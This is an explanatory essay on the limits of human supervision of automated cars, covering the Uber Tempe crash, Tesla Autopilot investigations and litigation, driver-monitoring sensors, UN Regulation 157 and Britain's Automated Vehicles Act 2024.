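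Uber relied on rules to keep the operator attentive. It banned phones and told operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. It could have enforced these rules with the cameras in the cars, but managers checked the recordings infrequently, usually only after someone had reported a colleague. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 operators using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone at the wheel. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of Vasquez before the crash. She had completed this route in autonomous mode 73 times and received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

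The 18 cases show that Uber knew its operators were sometimes not watching the road. Uber did not record how many videos it checked, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common phone use was.

An order that Arizona's governor signed 17 days before the crash required companies to submit a written statement about safety and legal compliance only if they tested cars with nobody inside. The state accepted an operator's presence as a safeguard without asking how the company would keep the operator alert.

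### How the NTSB ranked the causes

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively, and lacking adequate means to address their complacency. It attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's test division had no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing, as contributing factors.

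A long critique of the investigation on the website Visual Expert argues that this conclusion contradicts the NTSB's own analysis. The NTSB had reviewed research on people who monitor automation and found them "very poor at this task". It called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. If so, Uber gave her a job that people predictably do badly, and it seems odd to call her failure the main cause.

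A failure can be predictable and still cause a crash, and Herzberg would probably have lived if Vasquez had been watching. But much the same is true of Uber's decisions. Volvo's simulation suggests that its braking system would probably have saved her too. Uber also simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which kept an object's previous positions and allowed for jaywalkers. That version braked more than four seconds before the impact and avoided the collision. Uber ran this test itself, on software it had changed after the crash, but the result suggests that a better design could have prevented the death without any help from Vasquez.

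The evidence supports including Vasquez's failure among the causes but does not show that it was more important than Uber's choices. It may look like the main cause because it was the last failure before the crash, or nearly the last. Ranking it first is a weak guide to prevention, and the NTSB did not follow that ranking in its recommendations. It addressed all six to organisations: the federal road-safety regulator, Arizona, an association of state motor-vehicle officials, and Uber.

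The label "complacency" can also be questioned as too mild. Vasquez started a television show before the drive and left it on for 39 minutes, which is more deliberate than checking a reliable machine less often. The NTSB called the 26.5-second glance "deliberate engagement in visual distraction". Nobody can establish whether Vasquez would have done the same in an ordinary car.

In a separate statement, Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, described both Vasquez and Uber as complacent. He attributed Vasquez's complacency to 73 uneventful trips, and thought Uber had removed the second person from the car because everything was going well. He called the crash predictable "except for the exact time and place".

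### The criminal case

The NTSB does not assign legal blame, and US law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. County prosecutors in Arizona handled the criminal case. In a letter, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) explained that Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had passed on the charging decision to Yavapai because its own prosecutors had previously worked with Uber. The County Attorney found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", as Wamsley reported in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*, but recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further, according to Insurance Journal's *No Criminal Liability for Uber in Fatal 2018 Arizona Self-Driving Car Crash* (2019). The police had already called the crash "entirely avoidable".

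Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. Road-safety advocates objected that the case left out her employer, the carmaker and the designers of the road (Streetsblog, *Human Driver of 'Driverless' Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death*, 2020).

In July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was an "undesignated felony", which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed the probation. The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, asked for six months of unsupervised probation. He argued that Uber shared the blame for sending her out without a second employee, and that a crash had been bound to happen eventually. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury compared her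 conduct with the company's.

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test in the state eight days after the crash. Uber also settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme, as Fortune (2019) noted, but prosecutors charged only Vasquez.

Kevin Aziz Riad, an ordinary motorist, was using Tesla's Autopilot in 2019 when his car ran a red light and killed two people. He pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and, like the Uber operator, got probation, according to TRT World's *While Tesla driver's case ends, autopilot's ethical questions persist*. Civil courts can divide responsibility more finely than criminal courts, as a Florida jury did in 2025 when it held Tesla partly liable for a different Autopilot crash. Britain has passed a law protecting users of approved self-driving cars from prosecution for how the car drives.

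### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish, an anthropologist, argued that the human operator of a complex automated system can serve a similar purpose, because blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it. She drew on cases such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447, where public accounts focused on the operators' errors.

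Applying the term to Tempe implies that the operator, Vasquez, was blamed and that she had little control. The evidence for the first claim is much better. The criminal case plainly put the blame on her, though the NTSB's investigation did so less and criticised Uber at length. But she had working brakes and steering and a clear view of the road, and until the last two or three seconds she could have prevented the crash with an ordinary stop.

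The case against Vasquez rests on what she knew before the crash. She had completed at least three weeks of training, which covered the system's limits and included practice with dummies standing in for pedestrians. According to True Story Award's *I'm the Operator*, the phone ban was part of the first week, and a poster on the way out of the garage showed a driver looking at a phone, with the words "It Can Wait". She knew the car was a prototype. It had given up control 19 minutes before the crash, and she had taken over within three seconds of the alert. Arizona also forbids motorists to watch video while driving. On this view, research on how attention fades over time is irrelevant, because she never seriously tried to do the job she was paid for.

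That argument seems right about her own fault. Sterz and colleagues' conditions for moral responsibility include causal power, which Vasquez had, and epistemic access, which she would have had if she had looked up. Their condition of self-control is harder to judge, because hours of watching a car that rarely fails would wear down almost anyone's attention. But starting a video was a choice, and she could have left the phone in her bag.

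Her fault does not reduce Uber's, however. Uber knew that operators used their phones, rarely checked on them, removed the person most likely to notice, and switched off the braking system that could have made up for a lapse. "One job and one job only" describes what Uber told her to do, but it also means the system had very little else to prevent a crash.

Elish's term therefore fits Tempe only in part. It would fit much better if an operator had been watching the road, waited a second too long for the car to respond, as drivers did in the Volvo experiments, and then faced the same charge. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. That is a good question about the watchful operator, but Vasquez had several seconds to look up.

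### How people blame a supervising driver

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested how the public would judge different supervising drivers, including a watchful one. They asked 250 people to read about a crash online, with 50 assigned to each of five scenarios. In every scenario, a partly automated car had driven well for a long time, then reached an unfamiliar situation and signalled the driver to take over immediately. The driver failed to do so and the car crashed.

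The versions differed only in the driver's state. In one, the driver was paying full attention. In the others, the driver was looking for a podcast, wondering what to have for dinner, reading the news on the car's screen, or daydreaming about a holiday. Participants used 100-point scales to rate the driver's awareness and ability to intervene, and then how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer were.

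Participants held the driver far more responsible than anyone else, rating the car about 65 points lower and the manufacturer about 56 points lower. They blamed distracted drivers about 10 points more than the attentive one, but whether the driver had chosen the distraction or had drifted off made no significant difference. The law and most moral theories treat that distinction as important, and much of the argument over Vasquez depends on it.

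Participants rated a distracted driver's awareness about 31 points lower than an attentive driver's, and they associated lower awareness with less ability to take control. But this had no detectable effect on how much they blamed the driver, and they did not shift any blame to the car or its maker. Given the study's margins of error, a driver whom participants considered 30 points less able might have received up to about 7 points less blame, which is still small compared with the gap in blame between driver and manufacturer.

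Beckers and colleagues consider this pattern unreasonable because they hold that people should bear less responsibility when they have less control over the outcome. That is disputable in the scenarios where the driver chose the distraction, since a driver who reads the news has made themselves less able to respond. Blaming a driver who was paying attention but had no time to react is harder to defend.

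The exact results warrant some caution, partly because reading a short story about a crash is very different from hearing evidence in court. The researchers deliberately asked about responsibility in general, so some participants may have been judging who was legally in charge and others who deserved blame. Also, in the paper's summary of the long-daydream scenario, the driver stops paying attention for only "a few seconds". If participants saw the same wording, the experiment was a poor test of whether longer lapses attract more blame.

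In 2020 experiments cited by Beckers and colleagues, Awad and colleagues also found that people blame a human driver more than an automated system when both fail to avoid a crash. Both failed in Tempe, where the software did not predict Herzberg's path and Vasquez was not watching the road.

Beckers and colleagues point to studies in which people held the vehicle or its maker responsible when the person inside had no steering wheel, pedals or switch to override it. Those studies and their own results suggest that people judge a supervisor by whether a control was available, and give little weight to whether the supervisor could have used it in time. If the same is true outside cars, a company that adds a stop button to an AI system may shift the blame for the system's failures to the overseer, even if the button does little to prevent them.

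## Tesla Autopilot and the attempt to keep ordinary drivers attentive

Uber filmed its test operator, and its managers could have checked the recordings. Private motorists have no manager, so carmakers build the check into the car. Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system that combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering (Autosteer), shows how such checks work in ordinary use. Autopilot has led to a long federal investigation, a recall and a $243 million jury verdict.

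### What the sensors measure

Many cars monitor drivers by measuring torque, the twisting force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. Others point a camera at the driver's face. In *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, which used cars from 2017 to 2019, the Tesla, Nissan and Volvo models warned drivers who put too little force on the wheel, while the Cadillac warned drivers who looked away from the road.

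A torque reading shows that something is pulling on the steering wheel, but not where the driver is looking, and it may miss a hand that rests on the wheel without pulling. Drivers can also manipulate the wheel to feign attention, as some Autopilot users have done, according to research cited in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024). After investigating several crashes of partly automated cars, the NTSB, in *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, called steering-wheel monitoring inadequate, though it was the most common method of monitoring drivers.

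A camera can follow the driver's head or eyes. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* (Biondi, Horrey and Donmez, 2023) describes a study of everyday driving that separated "owl" glances, in which the head turns, from "lizard" glances, in which mainly the eyes move. Lizard glances were far more common, so a camera that follows only the head will miss many glances. But even a perfect eye-tracker would have classified most of the drivers who crashed on Volvo's test track as attentive.

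When a driver fails the check, the car shows a message, sounds an alert, or vibrates the wheel or seat. If a Tesla driver does not respond, Autopilot eventually switches off. Since the recall of December 2023, a driver who lets this happen repeatedly loses Autopilot for a week. The threat of a lock-out may improve a driver's habits, but it cannot help with a hazard that appears during the lapse that triggered the lock-out.

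### The crashes NHTSA reviewed

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot after several crashes involving first responders. By August 2023 it had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to be in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts them as follows.

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
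| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver seems to have cancelled Autosteer by accident | 111 | 0 |
| The car was using Full Self-Driving Beta, a more capable system | 75 | 1 |
| Excluded: another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Excluded: unrelated to Autopilot, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 81 | 7 |
| Excluded: cause could not be determined | 131 | 4 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

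The total of 956 crashes is a poor measure of the harm Autopilot did, because NHTSA excluded 377 of them. The 211 frontal crashes, which killed 14 people and injured 49, are the most informative about supervision.

NHTSA could work out how long the hazard had been in view before impact in 109 of these crashes. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for more than ten seconds in 19. The drivers in the Volvo experiments had about three seconds and mostly avoided the object. NHTSA also examined how drivers responded in 135 crashes. In 82% of them, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and in 78% the driver steered that late or not at all. In one of the fatal crashes, in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen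 the truck in time.

These drivers had met the criteria for paying attention that Tesla's software applied before the recall. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's warnings did not adequately ensure that drivers kept their attention on driving.

That conclusion seems right, but the evidence for it is indirect. NHTSA timed the drivers' responses from data logs, which record pedal use and steering, and inferred inattention when a driver did not respond to a visible hazard. The logs would look the same if the driver was watching the hazard and waiting for the car to brake. Some of the 135 drivers may have been doing this, in which case better attention checks would not have helped them.

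The review also covered only crashes, so it can't show how often drivers caught Autopilot's mistakes. Nordhoff's interviews with 103 users suggest that many do. In a rough word count of the transcripts, drivers switching Autopilot off because they expected it to fail came up 138 times, while Autopilot switching itself off because the driver had become complacent came up 19 times. Nordhoff recruited through online Tesla communities and 91% of the interviewees were men, so they were probably keener and better informed than the average owner.

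The review also does not show whether Autopilot makes driving safer or more dangerous overall. Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and only 18% of police-reported crashes in the United States involve airbags. Tesla's published crash rates are typically based on the same measure. NHTSA did not try to calculate its own rate and called the true rate uncertain. According to Nordhoff, it is still unclear whether partial automation has any safety benefit beyond that of ordinary crash-avoidance systems.

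### Steering that cancels the steering

Crashes in which drivers accidentally cancelled Autosteer show how a check on the driver can work against the rest of the design. Autopilot required drivers to apply some force to the wheel to show they were paying attention, but too much force switched off Autosteer and left the cruise control running. The car then kept its speed and drifted out of its lane, and the driver may not have realised that nobody was steering. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened within five seconds of the override.

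When a driver steered, Autopilot resisted and then shut off, whereas other manufacturers' systems allowed the steering and then resumed lane-centring on their own. NHTSA thought Autopilot's response could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. It called Tesla an industry outlier for combining a weak check on drivers' attention with a system that could operate in many conditions.

NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot", saying it suggests the driver is not in control. Nordhoff cites research by Teoh of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that compared the names of five Level 2 systems. People who heard "Autopilot" were the most likely to think it safe to take their hands off the wheel or talk to passengers while the system was on.

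Drivers' expectations affect some of their behaviour. In *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (2021), Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin gave 96 people training that described a car's steering assistance as either more or less capable, regardless of its real ability. On public roads, those told it was more capable were more likely to take their hands off the wheel, even when the car was the less capable version. But the training made no difference to how quickly drivers responded later, on a test track, when the car drifted out of its lane or came up behind a slow vehicle. Several drivers from both training groups left the cruise control to brake for the slow vehicle.

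The surprise itself had more effect. Afterwards, drivers in every group kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more, though their stated trust in the car did not fall significantly. The session lasted about four hours, so the study cannot show whether drivers would have stayed this cautious through a month of uneventful commuting.

### The recall and the inquiry into whether it worked

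On 12 December 2023, after two months of meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled all its models equipped with any version of Autopilot. Its filing stated that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), the remedy had five parts:

- a setting that lets the driver start Autopilot with a single pull of the control, so that an accidental override also cancels the cruise control and the car slows noticeably
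- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and signs away from highways
- more monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on
- the one-week suspension, after three or five forced shut-offs depending on whether the car has a cabin camera
- larger warning text, placed higher on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y

NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked. By early May it knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software. Nine were frontal crashes, six involved a loss of traction, and in five the driver had accidentally overridden the system. Its test centre covered the cabin camera and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the recall. In cars already on the road, the single-pull setting was off by default. Owners had to turn it on in a menu, and drivers could change it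 while driving. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring that takes place after Autopilot starts.

The 20 crashes show that the recall did not eliminate the problem, but without the distance driven, they can't show whether the recall reduced it. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the new software, along with counts of warnings and suspensions, which could show whether the recall helped. NHTSA appears not to have published an outcome by late 2026.

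### How drivers change over weeks

*Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* found that drivers who received warnings got them more often over the course of the study. If drivers learn what satisfies the sensors, warnings should instead become rarer with practice. For six to eight weeks, 30 people who had never used Level 2 automation commuted near Salt Lake City in one of five car models, while cameras recorded them and the road. The researchers analysed 297 hours of interstate driving, 124 of them with the automation on.

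The paper takes this as a sign that drivers paid attention to the road differently as they grew comfortable. That is plausible, but only one of the 30 drivers used the Cadillac, which monitored the driver's eyes. For the other 29, more warnings meant less force on the wheel, and a driver could relax their grip while watching the road as carefully as before.

The video also showed that drivers texted little in the first week and much more afterwards. With the automation on, they spent more time on phones, the radio and other secondary tasks than when they had chosen to drive manually. But they tended to choose manual driving in heavy traffic or bad weather, when most people would probably put the phone down anyway. The researchers had anticipated this and told each driver to leave the automation off for one randomly chosen day a week. Overall, secondary tasks were no more common with automation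 than on those days, although drivers listened to the radio more.

This comparison is better than those in most road studies, and it counts against the idea that Level 2 automation by itself makes drivers pick up their phones. But it comes from only 30 people, who had cameras in the car and more training than most owners get.

Drivers can lose vigilance without picking up a phone or anything else. Biondi and colleagues summarise a road study in which people drove a Volvo, a Tesla, a Nissan and a Cadillac, both manually and at Level 2. Their vigilance declined more with the automation on, by an amount that varied with the car. Greenlee and colleagues also found a decline, which they measured with button presses. A driver in this state may be facing forwards with both hands on the wheel, in which case neither a torque sensor nor a camera will detect the lapse.

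### Full Self-Driving (Supervised)

Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers and brakes on ordinary streets as well as highways. Despite the name, it is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch for any mistake it might make at a junction.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into reports of cars running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road while using Tesla's Full Self-Driving system. Ott (2026) reported in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that by December the agency was looking at 62 complaints and that the investigation covered 2.9 million cars. Many of the drivers involved in accidents said the car had given no warning. Tesla has responded, to regulators and in court, that it has repeatedly told drivers that the system cannot drive by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times.

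Under the SAE definitions, Tesla is right that a Level 2 driver cannot count on a warning. This makes red lights demanding, because the driver has to overrule the car while there is still room to stop, even though it may be about to brake on its own. A driver who has watched it stop correctly at hundreds of lights has good reason to wait another second.

In October 2024, NHTSA opened another investigation, into how Tesla's Full Self-Driving handles fog, sun glare and dust, after a Tesla using the system killed a pedestrian. The system relies on cameras, and Tesla added software meant to detect when their view is degraded and alert the driver. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, the agency has evidence that the software can fail to recognise the problem, and that in some crashes it warned the driver too late. Bainbridge's question about who notices when an alarm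 is broken applies to this software too.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars. This stage typically precedes a potential recall, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. Outsiders can check little of the evidence. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all 55 documents in the public file were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

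A report that Autopilot or FSD was engaged during a fatal crash does not establish that the system contributed to it. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified the three crashes in federal records. NHTSA excluded 15 of the 29 fatal crashes in its Autopilot review because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was irrelevant or not fully on, or the cause was unclear.

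### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he was severely injured.

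Many similar cases had been dismissed or settled. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. In this case, Tesla again argued that the driver was to blame, but the court held that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot's design defective and let the main claims go to trial. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer.

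In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette University Law School (2025) reported. Tesla's share of the damages was $242.57 million, according to *Benavides v. Tesla*. More than $42 million was compensation, and the other $200 million was punitive damages, meant to punish a defendant and deter others. The punitive award therefore matters far more to a carmaker than the exact division of fault.

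Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (The Daily Record, 2026, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. In August, a manufacturers' trade association backed Tesla, arguing that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). Benavides's estate and Angulo replied that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla told the court that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, had caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash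 Verdict*). The appeal was still open then, so the verdict may not stand.

Tesla has a reasonable case against McGee, who was speeding and took his eyes off the road to find a phone. The jury evidently agreed, since it assigned him two-thirds of the fault. But a warning to the driver is a weaker defence when the victim is a bystander, who never agreed to supervise the car. Tesla's position is also hard to reconcile with its recall filing, in which it accepted that the controls might be too weak to prevent misuse. If a carmaker can foresee that some drivers will stop watching the road, telling them to keep watching doesn't seem enough.

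The jurors blamed the driver most, as did the participants in the survey by Beckers and colleagues. But the jurors had heard evidence about the design at trial, and they also held the company responsible, unlike the prosecutors after Tempe.

### What attention checks achieve

Better checks would probably have prevented some of these crashes. A driver who is looking for a phone or watching a video needs to look up, and the hazard was in view for at least five seconds in more than half of the frontal crashes that NHTSA could time. Biondi and colleagues cite an estimate that driver monitoring could save thousands of lives, though they consider the benefit unproven. The checks also have to be quick, because a car at McGee's speed travels about 28 metres a second.

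Current sensors cannot yet reliably tell whether a driver is paying attention. The motoring association AAA tested four monitoring systems, two that relied on steering and two that used cameras. The camera systems did better, but none of the four caught every lapse. In another study, described by Biondi and colleagues, four algorithms used drivers' glances, speed and steering to identify the driver's state. They were correct only about half the time when there was no distraction, and one fell to 30% under heavy distraction. Without a federal standard, each carmaker decides for itself what counts as attentive. The NTSB has recommended that the federal government set a performance standard for driver monitoring and make the technology compulsory.

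More accurate sensors would still check only the driver's eyes and hands, and the Volvo experiments showed that drivers can watch the road and hold the wheel without being ready to act. How quickly a driver responds to reminders may be a better measure of readiness, since Tivesten and colleagues found that drivers who responded slowly were more likely to crash later. But this measure would stop working if drivers learned to nudge the wheel at every reminder without thinking about the road.

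## Rules for cars that must ask before handing back control

Drivers using conditional automation (Level 3) do not have to watch the road, but they must respond when the car asks them to take over. People miss alarms, doze off and fall ill, so the rules need to cover what the car does when nobody responds and whether the person in the driving seat has committed an offence. A United Nations regulation addresses the car's behaviour, and a British statute the person's liability.

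### From the driver check to the emergency stop

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the approval rules for automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway for long periods without input from the driver. The original version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, which in practice limited the systems to traffic jams. Since January 2023, an amended version has allowed up to 130 km/h. The system may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. While the system is on, it must "manage all situations including failures".

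The driver can switch the system on only while sitting in the driver's seat with the belt fastened, and only if the car has passed a self-check and its data recorder is working. After that, the car monitors the driver, and the regulation prescribes a response to each lapse. (The legal texts call a takeover request a "transition demand".)

| What the driver does | What the car must do | When |
|---|---|---|
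| Leaves the seat | Issue a takeover request | After more than 1 second |
| Unbuckles the seat belt | Issue a takeover request | At once |
| Shows fewer than two signs of being available | Warn the driver, then issue a takeover request | Warning after 30 seconds without two signs, request at most 15 seconds later |
| Does not respond to the request | Strengthen the warning and add vibration | Within 4 seconds of the request |
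| Still does not respond | Start a minimal risk manoeuvre | No sooner than 10 seconds after the request |

The car judges whether the driver is available from signs such as blinking, deliberate head or body movements, and use of the controls. Someone absorbed in a film will pass, because the check is only meant to establish that the driver is awake and in place. A driver who faints could sit unconscious for 55 seconds before the car begins to stop, or longer if the carmaker allows more than 10 seconds for the takeover. At 130 km/h, the car would travel about 2 km in those 55 seconds, which is tolerable only because it is still driving itself.

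If the car knows about an event in advance, such as its motorway exit, it must ask the driver to take over while there is still time to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. For roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, it must ask as soon as it detects them. Any film on the car's own screen stops when the request begins. The car keeps driving while it waits for a response, and may slow down but should not normally stop.

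At the handover, the regulation applies a stricter test than availability. If the driver responds by taking hold of the wheel, the car gives up control only after confirming that the driver is attentive, for example that they are looking mainly at the road ahead or the mirrors. However, a driver can bypass this test and take over by braking while holding the wheel.

If nobody takes over, the car performs the minimal risk manoeuvre. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, aiming to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. The driver can still take control during the manoeuvre. Once the car has stopped, the system stays off until the driver next starts the engine.

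At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in the 10 seconds after it asks the driver to take over, and needs roughly another 160 metres to stop if it brakes at about 4 m/s². The regulation requires its sensors to have a range of only 150 metres at that speed, which the car covers in about four seconds. The 10 seconds therefore cannot be meant for an obstacle that suddenly appears in the lane. The car has to brake for such an obstacle by itself, with full force if necessary, and 150 metres is enough to stop from 130 km/h on a dry road.

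### How authorities test the car

A carmaker seeking approval under UN Regulation No. 157 must document how the system works and why it is safe. The approval authority audits this documentation, simulates faults in the system, and then has the car tested on a track and on public roads. Computer simulation can add to these tests but cannot replace them.

One track test closely resembles the Volvo experiments. A vehicle ahead moves out of the lane and reveals a stationary car, motorcycle or pedestrian dummy, and the automated car has to avoid it without help. Another test checks that the car doesn't brake hard for something harmless, such as a small branch. False alarms of this kind led Uber to delay emergency braking in its test cars. The authority chooses the speeds and positions, and includes some collisions that no system could avoid, to check that the car still responds. Testers also check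 that the car stops if the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request.

Two further rules would have mattered in earlier cases. When the driver switches the system off, the car must not fall back to partial automation. Tesla's Autopilot did this when drivers accidentally cancelled the steering, leaving the cruise control running. Automatic emergency braking must also stay on after the system is off.

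The tests have limits. The authority must simulate a fault in at least one component, but need not test several at once. The car must avoid a pedestrian crossing in front of it at up to 60 km/h, but above that speed it only needs "strategies to reduce the potential for a collision". More importantly for handovers, the track tests examine only the car. They can show that a request was loud and the stop was smooth, but not how well ordinary people would drive in the first half-minute after looking up from a film.

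UN Regulation No. 157 may also become less important. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) records a proposal to exempt lane-keeping systems approved under a separate UN regulation on automated driving systems in general.

### Why Britain decided not to make the user watch

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* grew out of *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a report by the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, the official law-reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland. The commissions recommended that a car count as self-driving only if it is safe even when nobody is monitoring it.

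Their main reason was the "problem of passivity", their term for the difficulty with monitoring that Bainbridge described. The Law Commissions concluded that the law should not hold people accountable for failing to notice problems once their attention has wandered. The people they consulted also wanted a clear line between systems that need attention and systems that don't, so that drivers would not confuse the two.

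The Law Commissions applied this more strictly than others had. SAE International's taxonomy suggests that a Level 3 user should respond to an evident failure, such as a burst tyre, even without a request. Users should also respond to "obvious circumstances" under German law and to emergency vehicles under French law. The Law Commissions rejected all three positions. They argued that even fully engaged drivers often fail to cope with a burst tyre, and that a user who is deaf or playing loud music may not hear a siren. If a car cannot deal with floods or ambulances, it should detect this and issue a request or stop safely.

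They did think that someone who isn't watching could remain "receptive" to a request, on three conditions. The request must use vibration as well as light and sound, it must give the user enough time to regain situation awareness, and the car must reduce the danger if they do not take over.

### The user-in-charge and the company

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the person in the driving seat of an authorised car becomes a "user-in-charge" while the car drives itself. A user-in-charge is not guilty of offences arising from the way the car is driven, such as speeding or running a red light. The user keeps a driver's other duties, and the Law Commissions give the examples of holding a licence, staying sober, insuring the car and making sure children wear seat belts.

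The immunity ends if the car has issued a proper takeover request and the time allowed has run out. It also does not cover unpaid tolls, a car the user leaves parked illegally, or a user who has tampered with the car to make it drive itself where it shouldn't. But if the car breaches its authorisation requirements by failing to deal safely with an unanswered request, the user keeps the immunity for offences that result.

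Users who take over also have some protection from the car's earlier mistakes. The Law Commissions imagined a car that turns the wrong way into a one-way street just before its user takes control. Under the Act, that user commits no offence as long as they drive as well as a careful and competent driver would in the circumstances.

A user who relies on the immunity in court must prove that the car was driving itself and that the takeover period had not expired. That could be difficult without the car's data. Under the UN regulation, the car's recorder logs when the system was on and when it asked the user to take over, but the times only have to be accurate to within one second.

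Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that is generally responsible for keeping the car safe and legal when it drives itself. The company must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. The government must set requirements that make the takeover period long enough and ensure the car keeps driving safely throughout it. If a car does something that would be a traffic offence if a human were driving, ministers may suspend or withdraw its authorisation.

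The Law Commissions wanted a regulator to ask the company how a mistake happened and then choose a sanction, rather than fine it automatically. A human driver might pay £130 for stopping in a box junction, but a fine of that size would mean little to a carmaker. A suspension could stop all its cars from driving themselves. A 2018 law already makes the insurer pay people injured in a crash, without proof that anyone was at fault.

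These rules would not have helped Uber's operator in Tempe or the Tesla driver in Key Largo. Both cars needed a human to supervise them, and the Act leaves drivers of such cars fully responsible. The Law Commissions recommended making it an offence to market an unauthorised car as "self-driving". Tesla uses that term in the name of its Level 2 system.

### How much of the Act is in force

Very little of this applies yet. Since 1 January 2026, existing offences of tampering with a vehicle and fitting unsuitable parts have also covered software. Most of the rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology legislation. But the official text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, updated to 12 June 2026, still labels both the authorisation scheme and the user's immunity "prospective", meaning not yet in force.

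Ministers cannot authorise any car until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, which must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain* reported that the government was still collecting views on how to implement the Act until March 2026. Any motorist is therefore unlikely to have had the immunity by December 2026.

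### Late requests, distracted users and stopped cars

Ten seconds may be too short for some people. The Law Commissions admitted that there was no clear evidence on how long people need, although reviews suggested that 10 seconds might be adequate. In one experiment on takeover times, drivers took nearly 20 seconds on average. The rules address this by having the car keep driving while it waits, and slow to a stop if the driver takes too long. The Law Commissions also expect each company to justify the time it has chosen.

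This is a good solution as long as the car still works. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power, the UN regulation lets the car begin stopping immediately and accepts that the car may no longer meet the normal requirements, so the driver gets the least warning when help is most needed.

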